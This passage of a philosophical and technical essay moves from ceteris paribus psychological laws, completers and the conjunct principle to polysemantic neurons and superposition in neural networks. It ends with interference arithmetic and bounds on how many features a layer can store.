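So if the principles and the completer condition are all correct, no psychological law is true. Schiffer could accept that conclusion, but Fodor couldn't, and Mott took it as a reason to give up the assumption behind the condition.

Fischer Servi doubts both override and the conjunct principle. Her counterexample to override is the law that a newborn baby's desire for milk makes it search for the breast. She thinks that this law can fail for physical reasons but that no contrary desire or belief could override it. She may well be right about newborns, but the derivation needs an overriding state only for the law it starts from. Giving up override for newborns would save the law about them, but the derivation would still count against the law about thirsty adults.

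It is also doubtful that the conjunct principle is the source of the contradiction. A brain state can coherently have one completer for drinking and another for refusing to drink, because the two completers need never be present at the same time. The contradiction comes from a truth condition on which any completer, however unusual, is enough for a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example of James Woodward's that shows this without any conjunction of states. On Fodor's account, it is a true ceteris paribus law that all charged particles accelerate at $n$ metres per second squared, whatever the value of $n$, because some arrangement of other factors would produce exactly that acceleration. But a particle that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared doesn't accelerate at 2, so exclusion already fails.

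Kowalenko makes a similar point with a race between Achilles and a turtle. Turtles would outrun people if an unknown kind of cosmic radiation boosted the turtles' muscles, and that radiation would count as a completer under Fodor's definition. Kowalenko considers requiring completers to appear in other established laws as well, which would exclude the radiation. He still finds the result unsatisfactory because it presupposes strict laws that psychology probably doesn't have.

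### Keeping the laws without completers

One can keep all three of Mott's principles by giving the laws a different truth condition. On Silverberg's, as Earman and Roberts describe it, $\mathrm{cp}(A \to B)$ is true if $B$ is true in all the suitably idealised possible worlds where $A$ is true that are otherwise most like the actual world. What counts as suitable depends on the scientific context. In the relevant worlds where people are thirsty, they presumably don't think that their drinks are poisoned, and they drink. In the relevant worlds where they are thirsty and do think so, they refuse. Line 5 no longer follows, because the worlds that make the law about thirst true needn't include any in which $D$ is true.

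Silverberg connected this with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can lead us to withdraw a conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, anything that follows from $A$ also follows from $A \;\&\; D$. In a non-monotonic logic, we can expect someone to drink when we learn that they are thirsty, then withdraw that expectation when we learn that they also suspect poison.

Fischer Servi objects that the logics most closely related to Silverberg's account don't match the way people use psychological laws. In these logics, thirst is only a "soft reason" to expect drinking, so one can't conclude outright that a thirsty person will drink, and then act on that conclusion. People do draw such conclusions, and correct them later if necessary. She adds that these logics have trouble with conflicts. If angry people are aggressive and shy people are not, and Bob is both angry and shy, the logics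 don't settle whether Bob is aggressive unless someone ranks the two properties. This limitation is real, but it doesn't help Mott's argument, because the law about thirsty people who suspect poison is more specific than the law about thirsty people, which is an obvious reason to give it priority.

Earman and Roberts complain instead that Silverberg's proposal may explain what a ceteris paribus law means, but not how to test one. They think that philosophers shouldn't look for truth conditions for these laws, and that the achievements of the special sciences (roughly, those other than fundamental physics) don't depend on having them. They do say what people usually seem to mean by a ceteris paribus law. There must be conditions in which the generalisation is at least approximately true, and those conditions must hold in most of its intended applications. Scientists must also be unable to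 produce violations systematically with the techniques of the science in question.

This last requirement, which Earman and Roberts take from Mott, fits badly with the override principle. If every psychological law has some mental state that overrides it, and psychologists can induce that state, they can produce violations whenever they like. Telling a thirsty person that the glass contains poison would often be enough. Fischer Servi reports that Mott thought it practically impossible to construct experiments that manipulate people's intentions. That might reduce the conflict, but Mott's claim is hard to believe in this example. One could instead restrict the law to thirsty people who don't suspect poison. Earman and Roberts allow this kind of change, but note that the new law may be weaker and less simple than the old one, and so might not qualify as a law on some accounts of laws.

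Rupert keeps the laws by taking them to link desires to psychological forces rather than to actions. On his view, a desire always exerts the same force, and a separate "combinatorial law" determines what a person does when several forces act at once. He compares this to a thrown baseball, whose path depends on the earth's gravity together with all the other forces on it. Someone who refuses a glass because they fear poison is still pushed towards drinking by thirst, but the fear pushes harder the other way. The law about thirst isn't overridden, because the force it links to thirst is still present.

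Rupert's view removes the contradiction, but it requires some way to learn about the force other than watching what people do. Earman and Roberts raise this kind of objection to Nancy Cartwright's view that laws describe capacities and that unforeseen factors can always interfere with those capacities. If any behaviour is compatible with the laws, it is unclear how anyone could confirm them. The objection is weaker against Rupert, because his combinatorial laws are supposed to yield definite predictions in typical cases.

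### The child who knocks down the blocks

Fischer Servi's objection to the conjunct principle starts from Marvin Minsky's example of a sleepy child who wants to go on building with blocks. The child will often resist sleep, then suddenly kick the blocks down and go to sleep. So wanting to build and wanting to sleep together lead to kicking the blocks down, other things being equal. But wide-awake children also kick down their towers, because they love to see them fall. So wanting to build and loving to destroy the tower together lead to kicking it down too.

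She suggests that these two pairs of desires, though different psychological states, could have the same functional role. Each pair would be a conflict that leads a child to kick down the blocks. If so, the brain state of the child who loves destruction could also realise wanting to build and wanting to sleep together. It needn't realise wanting to sleep, because it might lack something that all realisers of that desire share. The conjunct principle would then be false.

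The weak point is the claim that the two pairs of desires have the same role. They share one effect, but their other typical causes and effects are quite different. Fischer Servi describes the sleepy child as going to sleep after kicking down the tower. The other child would probably build a new one. Long periods without sleep cause only one of the pairs. Fodor's standard for realisers gives the same result, because the brain state of the wide-awake child would have no completers for most of the laws about children who want to build and want to sleep.

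The two children might share a third state, being in conflict about the tower, whose role is general enough for both brain states to fill. But then the example is about what realises that third state, and being in that state isn't the same as wanting to build and wanting to sleep. Fischer Servi acknowledges that the example is no proof and that the question is ultimately empirical. She has a stronger case for her more general point, that the structure of the physical system may not neatly reflect the structure of a complex mental state.

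The example shows how easily one can confuse being in two states with being in one state that has a complex description. In Mott's principle, $A \;\&\; D$ means that someone is in state $A$ and also in state $D$. A single state with a conjunctive content is different. For example, someone could want to own both gloves of a pair but have no desire to own the left one by itself. Whatever realises the desire for both then doesn't realise a desire for the left one, since there is no such desire. Similarly, a neuron that becomes active only when a picture contains a cat and a car together might represent the combination in a network that has no separate representation of cats. Neither case is a counterexample to the conjunct principle, which applies only where both states are present.

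### Sufficient, minimal and exact

Whether the conjunct principle is true depends on what "realiser" means. If a realiser is any sufficient condition for a state, the principle is true by logic, because whatever guarantees that someone is in both $A$ and $D$ guarantees that they are in $D$. On this reading, neurons 1, 3 and 4 realise alarm, and so does the whole network.

The principle fails if a realiser has to be minimal, with no parts the state could do without. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 together would then contain a realiser of alarm but would not themselves be one.

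This doesn't immediately rescue the completer condition from Mott's argument. Suppose that $R$ is a minimal realiser of thirst together with the belief about poison. At least in a finite system, $R$ contains a minimal realiser of thirst, $R'$. By line 1 of the derivation, $R'$ has a completer $C$ for drinking. If $R'$ and $C$ guarantee drinking, so does any larger state that includes both, such as $R$ and $C$ together. Line 5 then seems to follow without the conjunct principle.

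Schiffer's requirement that a completer cohere with the realiser rules this out. For $R'$ and $C$ to guarantee drinking, $C$ has to exclude anything that would stop the person from drinking, including the belief that the glass contains poison. $C$ can therefore occur with $R'$ but not with $R$, which includes that belief's realiser. On the sufficient-condition reading, this defence isn't available. $R$ is then a realiser of thirst in its own right, so the law about thirst is true only if $R$ has a completer that can occur alongside the belief. If the belief is decisive, $R$ has no such completer, and the law is false. The choice of reading therefore affects Mott's argument, although it doesn't help with Woodward's particles.

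Metaphysicians have had much the same disagreement about truthmakers. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *Truthmaking, Entailment, and the Conjunction Thesis* (2006), rejects the thesis that whatever makes a conjunction true also makes each conjunct true. He holds that a truthmaker must be that in virtue of which a proposition is true, and not just something that guarantees its truth. If Socrates is a philosopher and it is raining in Paris, these two facts together guarantee that Socrates is a philosopher, but the rain is no part of why he is one. Someone who thinks that guaranteeing a truth is enough for making it true will accept the thesis, and will accept that the two facts together make it true that Socrates is a philosopher.

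Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics has room for both relations. A state exactly verifies a statement if it is wholly relevant to the statement's truth, and inexactly verifies it if it contains an exact verifier. An exact verifier of "$P$ and $Q$" is the sum of an exact verifier of $P$ and an exact verifier of $Q$:

$$s \text{ exactly verifies } P \wedge Q \iff s = t \sqcup u, \text{ where } t \text{ exactly verifies } P \text{ and } u \text{ exactly verifies } Q$$

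The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for putting two states together. Rain and wind together exactly verify "it is rainy and windy". They verify "it is rainy" only inexactly, because the wind is irrelevant to it. So the principle that whatever verifies a conjunction also verifies each conjunct is true for inexact verification but false for exact verification.

In Fine's semantics, a state can exactly verify a statement without being the smallest state that does. Anything that exactly verifies one side of an "or" statement exactly verifies the whole statement, so rain and wind together exactly verify "it is rainy, or it is rainy and windy", even though the rain alone does too. Similarly, one could require every part of a realiser in a neural network to be relevant without requiring the realiser to be as small as possible. That might suit a network with backup components, like the one with two copies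 of the smoke neuron.

The conjunct principle holds in special cases even on the stricter readings. In Fine's formula, $t$ and $u$ can be the same state. A state that exactly verifies $P$ and exactly verifies $Q$ also exactly verifies their conjunction, because combining it with itself adds nothing. Similarly, if two features have the same minimal realiser, it is also a minimal realiser of the two together. So on the minimal reading, one thing realises two features only if they need exactly the same parts.

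The number that rises and falls with both red and fire engines is a possible example. If we consider only its layer, registering red and registering a fire engine have the same minimal realiser. But if the realisers also include the later subcircuits for naming the colour and the vehicle, as they included neurons 3 and 4 in the smoke network, then the two features share the number but nothing after it, and the realiser of both together is larger than the realiser of either one.

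## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

One neuron near the output of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes these examples from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. Geoffrey Hinton discussed the possibility for artificial networks as early as 1981, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), and neuroscientists usually call the same thing "mixed selectivity".

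Olah and colleagues use the broader term "multifaceted" for any neuron that responds to several different cases. Their neuron for dog heads facing either way is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because its two cases are related. Someone has to judge whether a neuron's cases are related, usually by looking at a list of the inputs that activate it most. This is risky because at least four kinds of neuron can produce nearly the same list.

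### Four neurons with similar top examples

Let $a$ be 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b$ the same way for cars. Let $c$ be 1 if the picture contains two bright round spots side by side. The spots could be a cat's eyes or a car's headlights, but they could also be an owl's eyes. The table gives the activation of each kind of neuron.

| Picture | Disjunctive: $\max(a, b)$ | Conjunctive: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | Wider property: $c$ | Weighted sum: $2a + b$ |
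|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owl only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Car only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the dataset has no owls, the disjunctive neuron and the wider-property neuron have identical lists. The weighted-sum neuron's list starts with pictures that contain both a cat and a car. If there are few of these, the rest of the list is cats and perhaps some cars. Every picture on the conjunctive neuron's list contains both, but a researcher who noted only the most obvious thing in each picture might still write "cat" for some and "car" for others.

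These neurons differ in what one can infer from their firing. If the disjunctive neuron fires, there is a cat or a car, and one needs other neurons to tell which. If the conjunctive neuron fires, there is both a cat and a car. If the wider-property neuron fires, one can be sure only that there are two bright spots, and the probability of a cat depends on how common cars and owls are. If the weighted-sum neuron has an activation of 2, there is a cat and no car, as long as each is either present or absent. If cats and cars can be more or less prominent, half a unit of cat with a full unit of car also gives 2.

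A neuron's kind depends on more than its incoming weights. With equal weights and no added constant, a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$, which is a sum, and adding a constant of −1 makes it conjunctive. A strictly disjunctive response requires something that stops the two inputs from adding up. Inhibition between them can do this, as it partly does in the dog-head circuit, but strong enough inhibition would silence the neuron when both inputs are present.

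Since every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, one can try to divide that sum between concepts. *DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron's weights and constant among several subunits, whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's sum before its non-linear function. A researcher can then study a cat part and a car part without changing what the network does. But any way of dividing the weights would give the same total, so the exact match isn't evidence that the network treats cats and cars separately. *DUNE* also measures whether the inputs that most activate each subunit resemble one another, which is better evidence but still depends on top examples.

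### Why the conjunct principle doesn't apply directly

Most reported neurons of this kind seem to compute a disjunction or a sum of their features. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to a cat without a car and to a car without a cat, whereas a conjunctive neuron would require both. Barez and colleagues define polysemanticity similarly, with a separate set of inputs for each concept and no condition on inputs that contain both.

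The conjunct principle (whatever realises two states together also realises each of them) therefore does not apply here. It requires a state that realises "cat" and "car" together, but the firing of 4e:55 indicates at most that there is a cat or a car. No similar principle holds for "or", because something can guarantee a cat or a car without guaranteeing a cat.

The neuron could still be part of what realises each feature. It might be active with one set of other neurons on pictures of cats and with a different set on pictures of cars, so that each combination realises one feature. The conjunct principle becomes relevant when a picture contains both a cat and a car and all these neurons are active at once.

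### "Cat or car", or "cat" with mistakes

4e:55 might detect only cats and sometimes be wrong, rather than detect cats or cars. Fodor raised a general version of this question in 1987. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but that a horse in poor light can also cause. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Any theory on which causes alone determine what a state represents will struggle to explain how a representation can be wrong.

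One influential response is that content depends on function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske held, roughly, that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In the classical versions of this view, functions come from evolution. Nicholas Shea allows them to come from learning too, which suits neural networks better. Landau and Keren add that content also depends on how later parts of the system use the state.

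On this view, whether 4e:55 makes a mistake when it fires at a car depends on why the network has the weights that cause this response. It is not a mistake if training kept those weights because they helped the network classify cars, but it probably is if they are a harmful side effect that training failed to remove. One could test this by switching the neuron off on pictures of cars. A drop in accuracy would suggest the network uses the response, while an improvement would suggest the neuron had been wrongly pushing it towards "cat". No change would be harder to interpret, because other neurons might do the same job.

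Such a test measures what the neuron does now rather than why training produced it. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" describes a case with the same present organisation but a different history, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical duplicate of a person. Similarly, a network whose weights matched InceptionV1's by pure chance would give the same results in every ablation. Shea's view implies that the chance network's states would have no settled content until it had begun to learn from feedback. If only present use matters, both networks' states have the same content.

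Some dog neurons in InceptionV1 also respond to cars. Olah and colleagues infer that this mixing is in some sense deliberate, because the previous layer had already separated cars from everything else. That is a good reason not to count the responses to cars as errors, but it doesn't settle whether each neuron has one disjunctive content, "dog or car", or two contents.

### One property that looks like two

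A neuron in a language model that fires for sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides may look polysemantic only because it responds to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* using 407 ambiguous words. They compared pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings and pairs that used different words with the same meaning. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, on a scale where 1 means that two activation vectors point in the same direction.

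Standard scores count some neurons as polysemantic, and about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word. The inputs came from a dataset of ambiguous words, so this isn't the rate for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons were no longer counted as polysemantic. They describe the correction as conservative, but the result suggests that shared words explain a minority of the cases.

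Related inputs can also inflate counts of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In a set of film reviews divided into two classes, over 60% of GPT-2's most active neurons for one class were also among the most active for the other, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But many of these shared neurons may respond to whatever film reviews have in common.

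Sometimes the researcher doesn't know about the wider property. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would probably call the direction polysemantic.

### The BERT illusion

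The examples that activate a neuron most can also suggest a clear meaning where there isn't one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events with their dates, and among sentences from novels, they described people handling objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested that the neuron had a single, simple meaning, but that meaning differed between datasets.

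Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of neurons, and in 14% of the random sets. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in activation space. People found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and that the four datasets occupy different regions of its activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent anything they have in common. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since some of them found patterns much more readily than others.

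The evidence does not show that neuron 221 represents songs, historical events and handling objects, because almost any random direction would appear to have several meanings by the same standard. There was some evidence of more general meaning, as the frequency of certain common words rose or fell steadily along the same neuron in all four datasets. This happened for only 1.9% of the combinations of neuron and word, though that is far more often than it would by chance.

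### Turning the axes

Even where a neuron really does respond to two features, this may only reflect the choice of axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and two neurons. Let $f_1$ be the amount of cat in a picture and $f_2$ the amount of car. At first, neuron 1 has activation $f_1$ and neuron 2 has activation $f_2$, so each responds to one feature. Now rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. The new activations are:

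$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons now depend on both features. Neuron 2 goes up with either, and neuron 1 goes up with cats and down with cars. But the cat direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the car direction $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are still at right angles, and later layers can recover both amounts exactly:

$$f_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

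For example, 3 units of cat and 1 of car give activations of about 1.41 and 2.83, and the formulas turn these back into 3 and 1. The features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons.

The rotation needs negative activations, so it works less well with ReLU. Two units of car alone give (−1.41, 1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 1.41). One unit each of cat and car also give (0, 1.41), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two pictures. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of the freedom to change axes, though it accepts that non-linear functions encourage networks to line features up with neurons. This explanation is convincing for the residual stream, whose axes have no special role, but less so for 4e:55, whose activation comes from a ReLU.

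### Circles, squares, pink and red

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for polysemantic neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They generated 500 simple pictures, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 features appeared. If $o_i$ is the count for feature $i$, the neuron's affinity for that feature and its entropy are:

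$$a_i = \frac{o_i}{\sum_j o_j}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Low entropy means that a few features dominate the neuron's top pictures. One low-entropy neuron, number 563 in the 16th block of layers, responded to circles, squares, pink and red, but only weakly to triangles and blue objects. In pictures of single objects, it was strongly active only if at least one of its preferred features was present, which suggests that it is not a conjunctive neuron, which would need all of them.

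The results of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues don't show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, although the researchers say they prove it. The study tested 16 features in layers of 1,024 neurons and didn't measure the angles between the features' directions. It also recorded the outputs of linear layers, which go into the residual stream without passing through a function like ReLU. A rotation could therefore make these neurons polysemantic even if every feature had its own dimension. Pink and red are also similar colours, so the neuron may respond to them as one range of colours rather than as two features.

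The study also links superposition to CLIP's tendency to attach properties to the wrong objects, as when the prompt "a green square" directs it to a red square and a green circle. For each pair of features, the study adds up the two affinities over the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy. Pairs with higher totals tended to be harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, though the paper calls this correlation weak.

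A more basic problem is that this measure doesn't distinguish features that share neurons from features that have separate ones. Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares. Each has an affinity of 1 for its own feature, so the total for the pair is 2. If both neurons instead respond equally to red and squares, all four affinities are 0.5, and the total is again 2. We can therefore learn little from the correlation about the effects of sharing.

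### Where polysemantic neurons come from

Superposition is the best-known explanation of polysemanticity. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. In the model that *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses, the most important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the network does not represent the least important.

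Chance can also lead a neuron to respond to several unrelated features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents this as a second explanation, compatible with the first. A network starts training with random weights, so some neurons happen to respond slightly to a given feature, and training strengthens these responses. A neuron that starts with the strongest response to two features can end up representing both. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 100 features picks one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one. With ten times as many features and neurons, about 50 pairs will share, which is the same proportion of the features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a similar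 mathematical result, that a constant fraction of features share neurons even though neurons outnumber features.

Shi and colleagues say that noise, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, can preserve these accidental overlaps during training. How often the features occur together should also matter. If cats and cars never appear in the same picture, sharing a neuron between them may not hurt the network's performance, because other neurons can show which one is present. If they often appear together, sharing is more likely to cause errors, so training is more likely to separate them.

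*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) mentions two more possible causes. One is dropout, which encourages a network to keep redundant copies of features by switching off neurons at random during training. The other is correlation in natural data, since features that tend to occur together may come to share neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* adds that language models split rare words into fragments, and the same fragment can appear in words with unrelated meanings.

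*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, but acknowledges that it does not demonstrate a real case of polysemanticity without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Measuring this would require knowing the directions of the network's features, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same activations they are trying to explain.

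## Storing more features than there are dimensions

At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another. A layer of $d$ neurons can still store more than $d$ features, an arrangement called superposition, if their directions overlap and only a few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires each feature's direction to overlap with at least one other's, and a single decoder (a procedure that computes feature values from the activation vector) to recover every feature to within some tolerance. By this definition, features at right angles to one another aren't in superposition, even if a rotation has made every neuron respond to several of them.

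### Interference

Let $f_i$ be the value of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ its direction, a vector of length 1. If the layer stores $n$ features, its activation vector is their weighted sum:

$$h = f_1\phi_1 + f_2\phi_2 + \dots + f_n\phi_n$$

A later neuron can estimate $f_i$ by projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$. This operation is the readout, and its result is:

$$\phi_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

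The terms after $f_i$ are interference. The overlap $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A feature whose value is zero adds nothing to the sum, so interference depends on how many features are active at once, which may be a tiny fraction of those the layer stores. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active.

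The smallest example has two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. One later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ to read feature 1, and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ to read feature 2. Both readings are exact as long as only one feature is active. If both are fully active, $h$ is 0, the same value as when neither is active.

Suppose that features 1 and 2 are each present in 5% of inputs, independently of each other. Both are present in only 0.25% of inputs, whereas a network that stored feature 1 and ignored feature 2 would be wrong about feature 2 in 5% of inputs. The ReLU is essential because, as Shi and colleagues calculate, the best linear readout would capture only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features were.

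### The toy models

Researchers had suspected for some time that networks use superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compressed a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tried to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

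The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a list of constants. The researchers generated synthetic data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained the networks to minimise squared error, with more weight on some features than others.

A version without the ReLU stored the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

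These arrangements make sense if one considers inputs with a single active feature. A negative overlap then does no harm, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A slightly negative constant in $b$ can also remove small positive readings, though it shrinks the correct ones too. Training can't avoid overlap altogether. Shi and colleagues explain that for $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least $n(n-d)/d$, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, which is exactly the pentagon's total.

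Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. If all the stored directions have length 1, a feature's score depends only on its overlaps with the others:

$$\text{score of feature } i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at values like these, and changing the sparsity made features jump from one arrangement to another. The researchers thought there was a good chance that some of this neatness was specific to the toy model.

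The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that were never active at the same time tended to get opposite directions. Features that always occurred together got directions at right angles if there was room, and neighbouring directions otherwise. If there wasn't room even for that, the network merged the pair and stored only the sum of the two values. A merged pair isn't in superposition, because no decoder can recover the two values separately.

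Giving features similar directions also has a drawback. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions and so strengthen each other's readings. This helps with most texts, but in a text about Christmas in July the network has to tell the two apart.

### Five features in a plane

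The pentagon's five directions are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.309$ and the other pairs by $\cos 144° \approx -0.809$. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and a feature counts as on for later neurons if its reading is above 0.31. The table shows the readings for three inputs.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
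|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The readout is correct when feature 1 is present alone, though only just, because its neighbours reach 0.309. It is also correct for features 1 and 2, whose directions are next to each other. But when features 1 and 3 are present, their sum lies exactly along the direction between them:

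$$\phi_1 + \phi_3 = 2\cos 72° \; \phi_2 \approx 0.618\,\phi_2$$

Feature 2 reads as on, although it is absent, and features 1 and 3 both read as off.

No other threshold would fix this. Keeping feature 2 off in this case requires a threshold of at least 0.618. But when features 2 and 4 are present, feature 2 reads only 0.191, so detecting it requires a threshold below that. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a general condition in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. For directions of length 1, one set of thresholds works for every combination of up to $k$ features if and only if, for each feature, the $k$ largest positive overlaps and the sizes of the $k-1$ most negative ones add up to less than 1. In the pentagon with $k = 2$, the total is $0.618 + 0.809 = 1.427$, which is more than 1.

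A more elaborate decoder could still succeed by taking the vector's length into account. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and at most two are present, only features 1 and 3 together produce the vector $0.618\,\phi_2$. Feature 2 alone produces a longer vector in the same direction, so the decoder could distinguish the two inputs. This fails if features can be partly present, because feature 2 at a strength of 0.618 then produces the same vector as features 1 and 3, and no decoder can distinguish inputs with identical activations.

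A state can encode two features without letting later neurons read either of them. Whether $0.618\,\phi_2$ realises features 1 and 3 depends on what realising requires. The vector has the right causes, since the network produced it by adding a full unit of each of those features. If features are always either fully present or absent, it also carries the information that both are present. But it has none of the effects that features 1 and 3 normally have on later neurons. If a realiser must have those effects, the vector realises neither feature, and perhaps realises feature 2 by mistake. If carrying the information is enough, it realises both, at least when features are never partly present.

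The conjunct principle holds on either view. If the vector realises both features together, it also realises each, and if it realises neither, the principle does not apply. But combining a realiser of one state with a realiser of another does not always give a realiser of both. When two activation vectors are added, each can cancel most of the effect the other would have had on later neurons, whereas wind and rain are both still present when they occur together.

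Such collisions are rare if features are sparse. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 1.1% of inputs contain exactly two features that aren't neighbours. If each is present 0.5% of the time, only about 0.012% do, which is nearly 90 times fewer. But even a rare collision matters if that combination of features is important.

### How many features fit

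In high-dimensional spaces, directions can be much closer to perpendicular than they are in a plane. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument. Choose directions at random by setting each of their $d$ coordinates to either $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The probability that two of them overlap by more than $\mu$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. It follows that one can find at least about

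$$n \approx e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

directions in which no pair overlaps by more than $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.1, every angle is between about 84 and 96 degrees. The formula then guarantees roughly 270,000 directions in 5,000 dimensions and 72 billion in 10,000, because doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. (It guarantees only 12 in 1,000 dimensions, where there are obviously 1,000 perpendicular ones, so the true maximum can be far higher than the formula suggests.)

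Nearly perpendicular pairs aren't enough, though, because interference from several active features can add up. If $k$ features are active, each with a value of at most 1, the total interference could be almost $k\mu$. Keeping it below an error $\varepsilon$ requires $\mu = \varepsilon/k$. Since the number of dimensions grows with $1/\mu^2$, it grows with the square of $k$:

$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

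Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better if it has to work for every combination of $k$ features, because the number of dimensions it needs grows at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$. They also show that adding a constant and a function like ReLU to the readout does not substantially change this limit.

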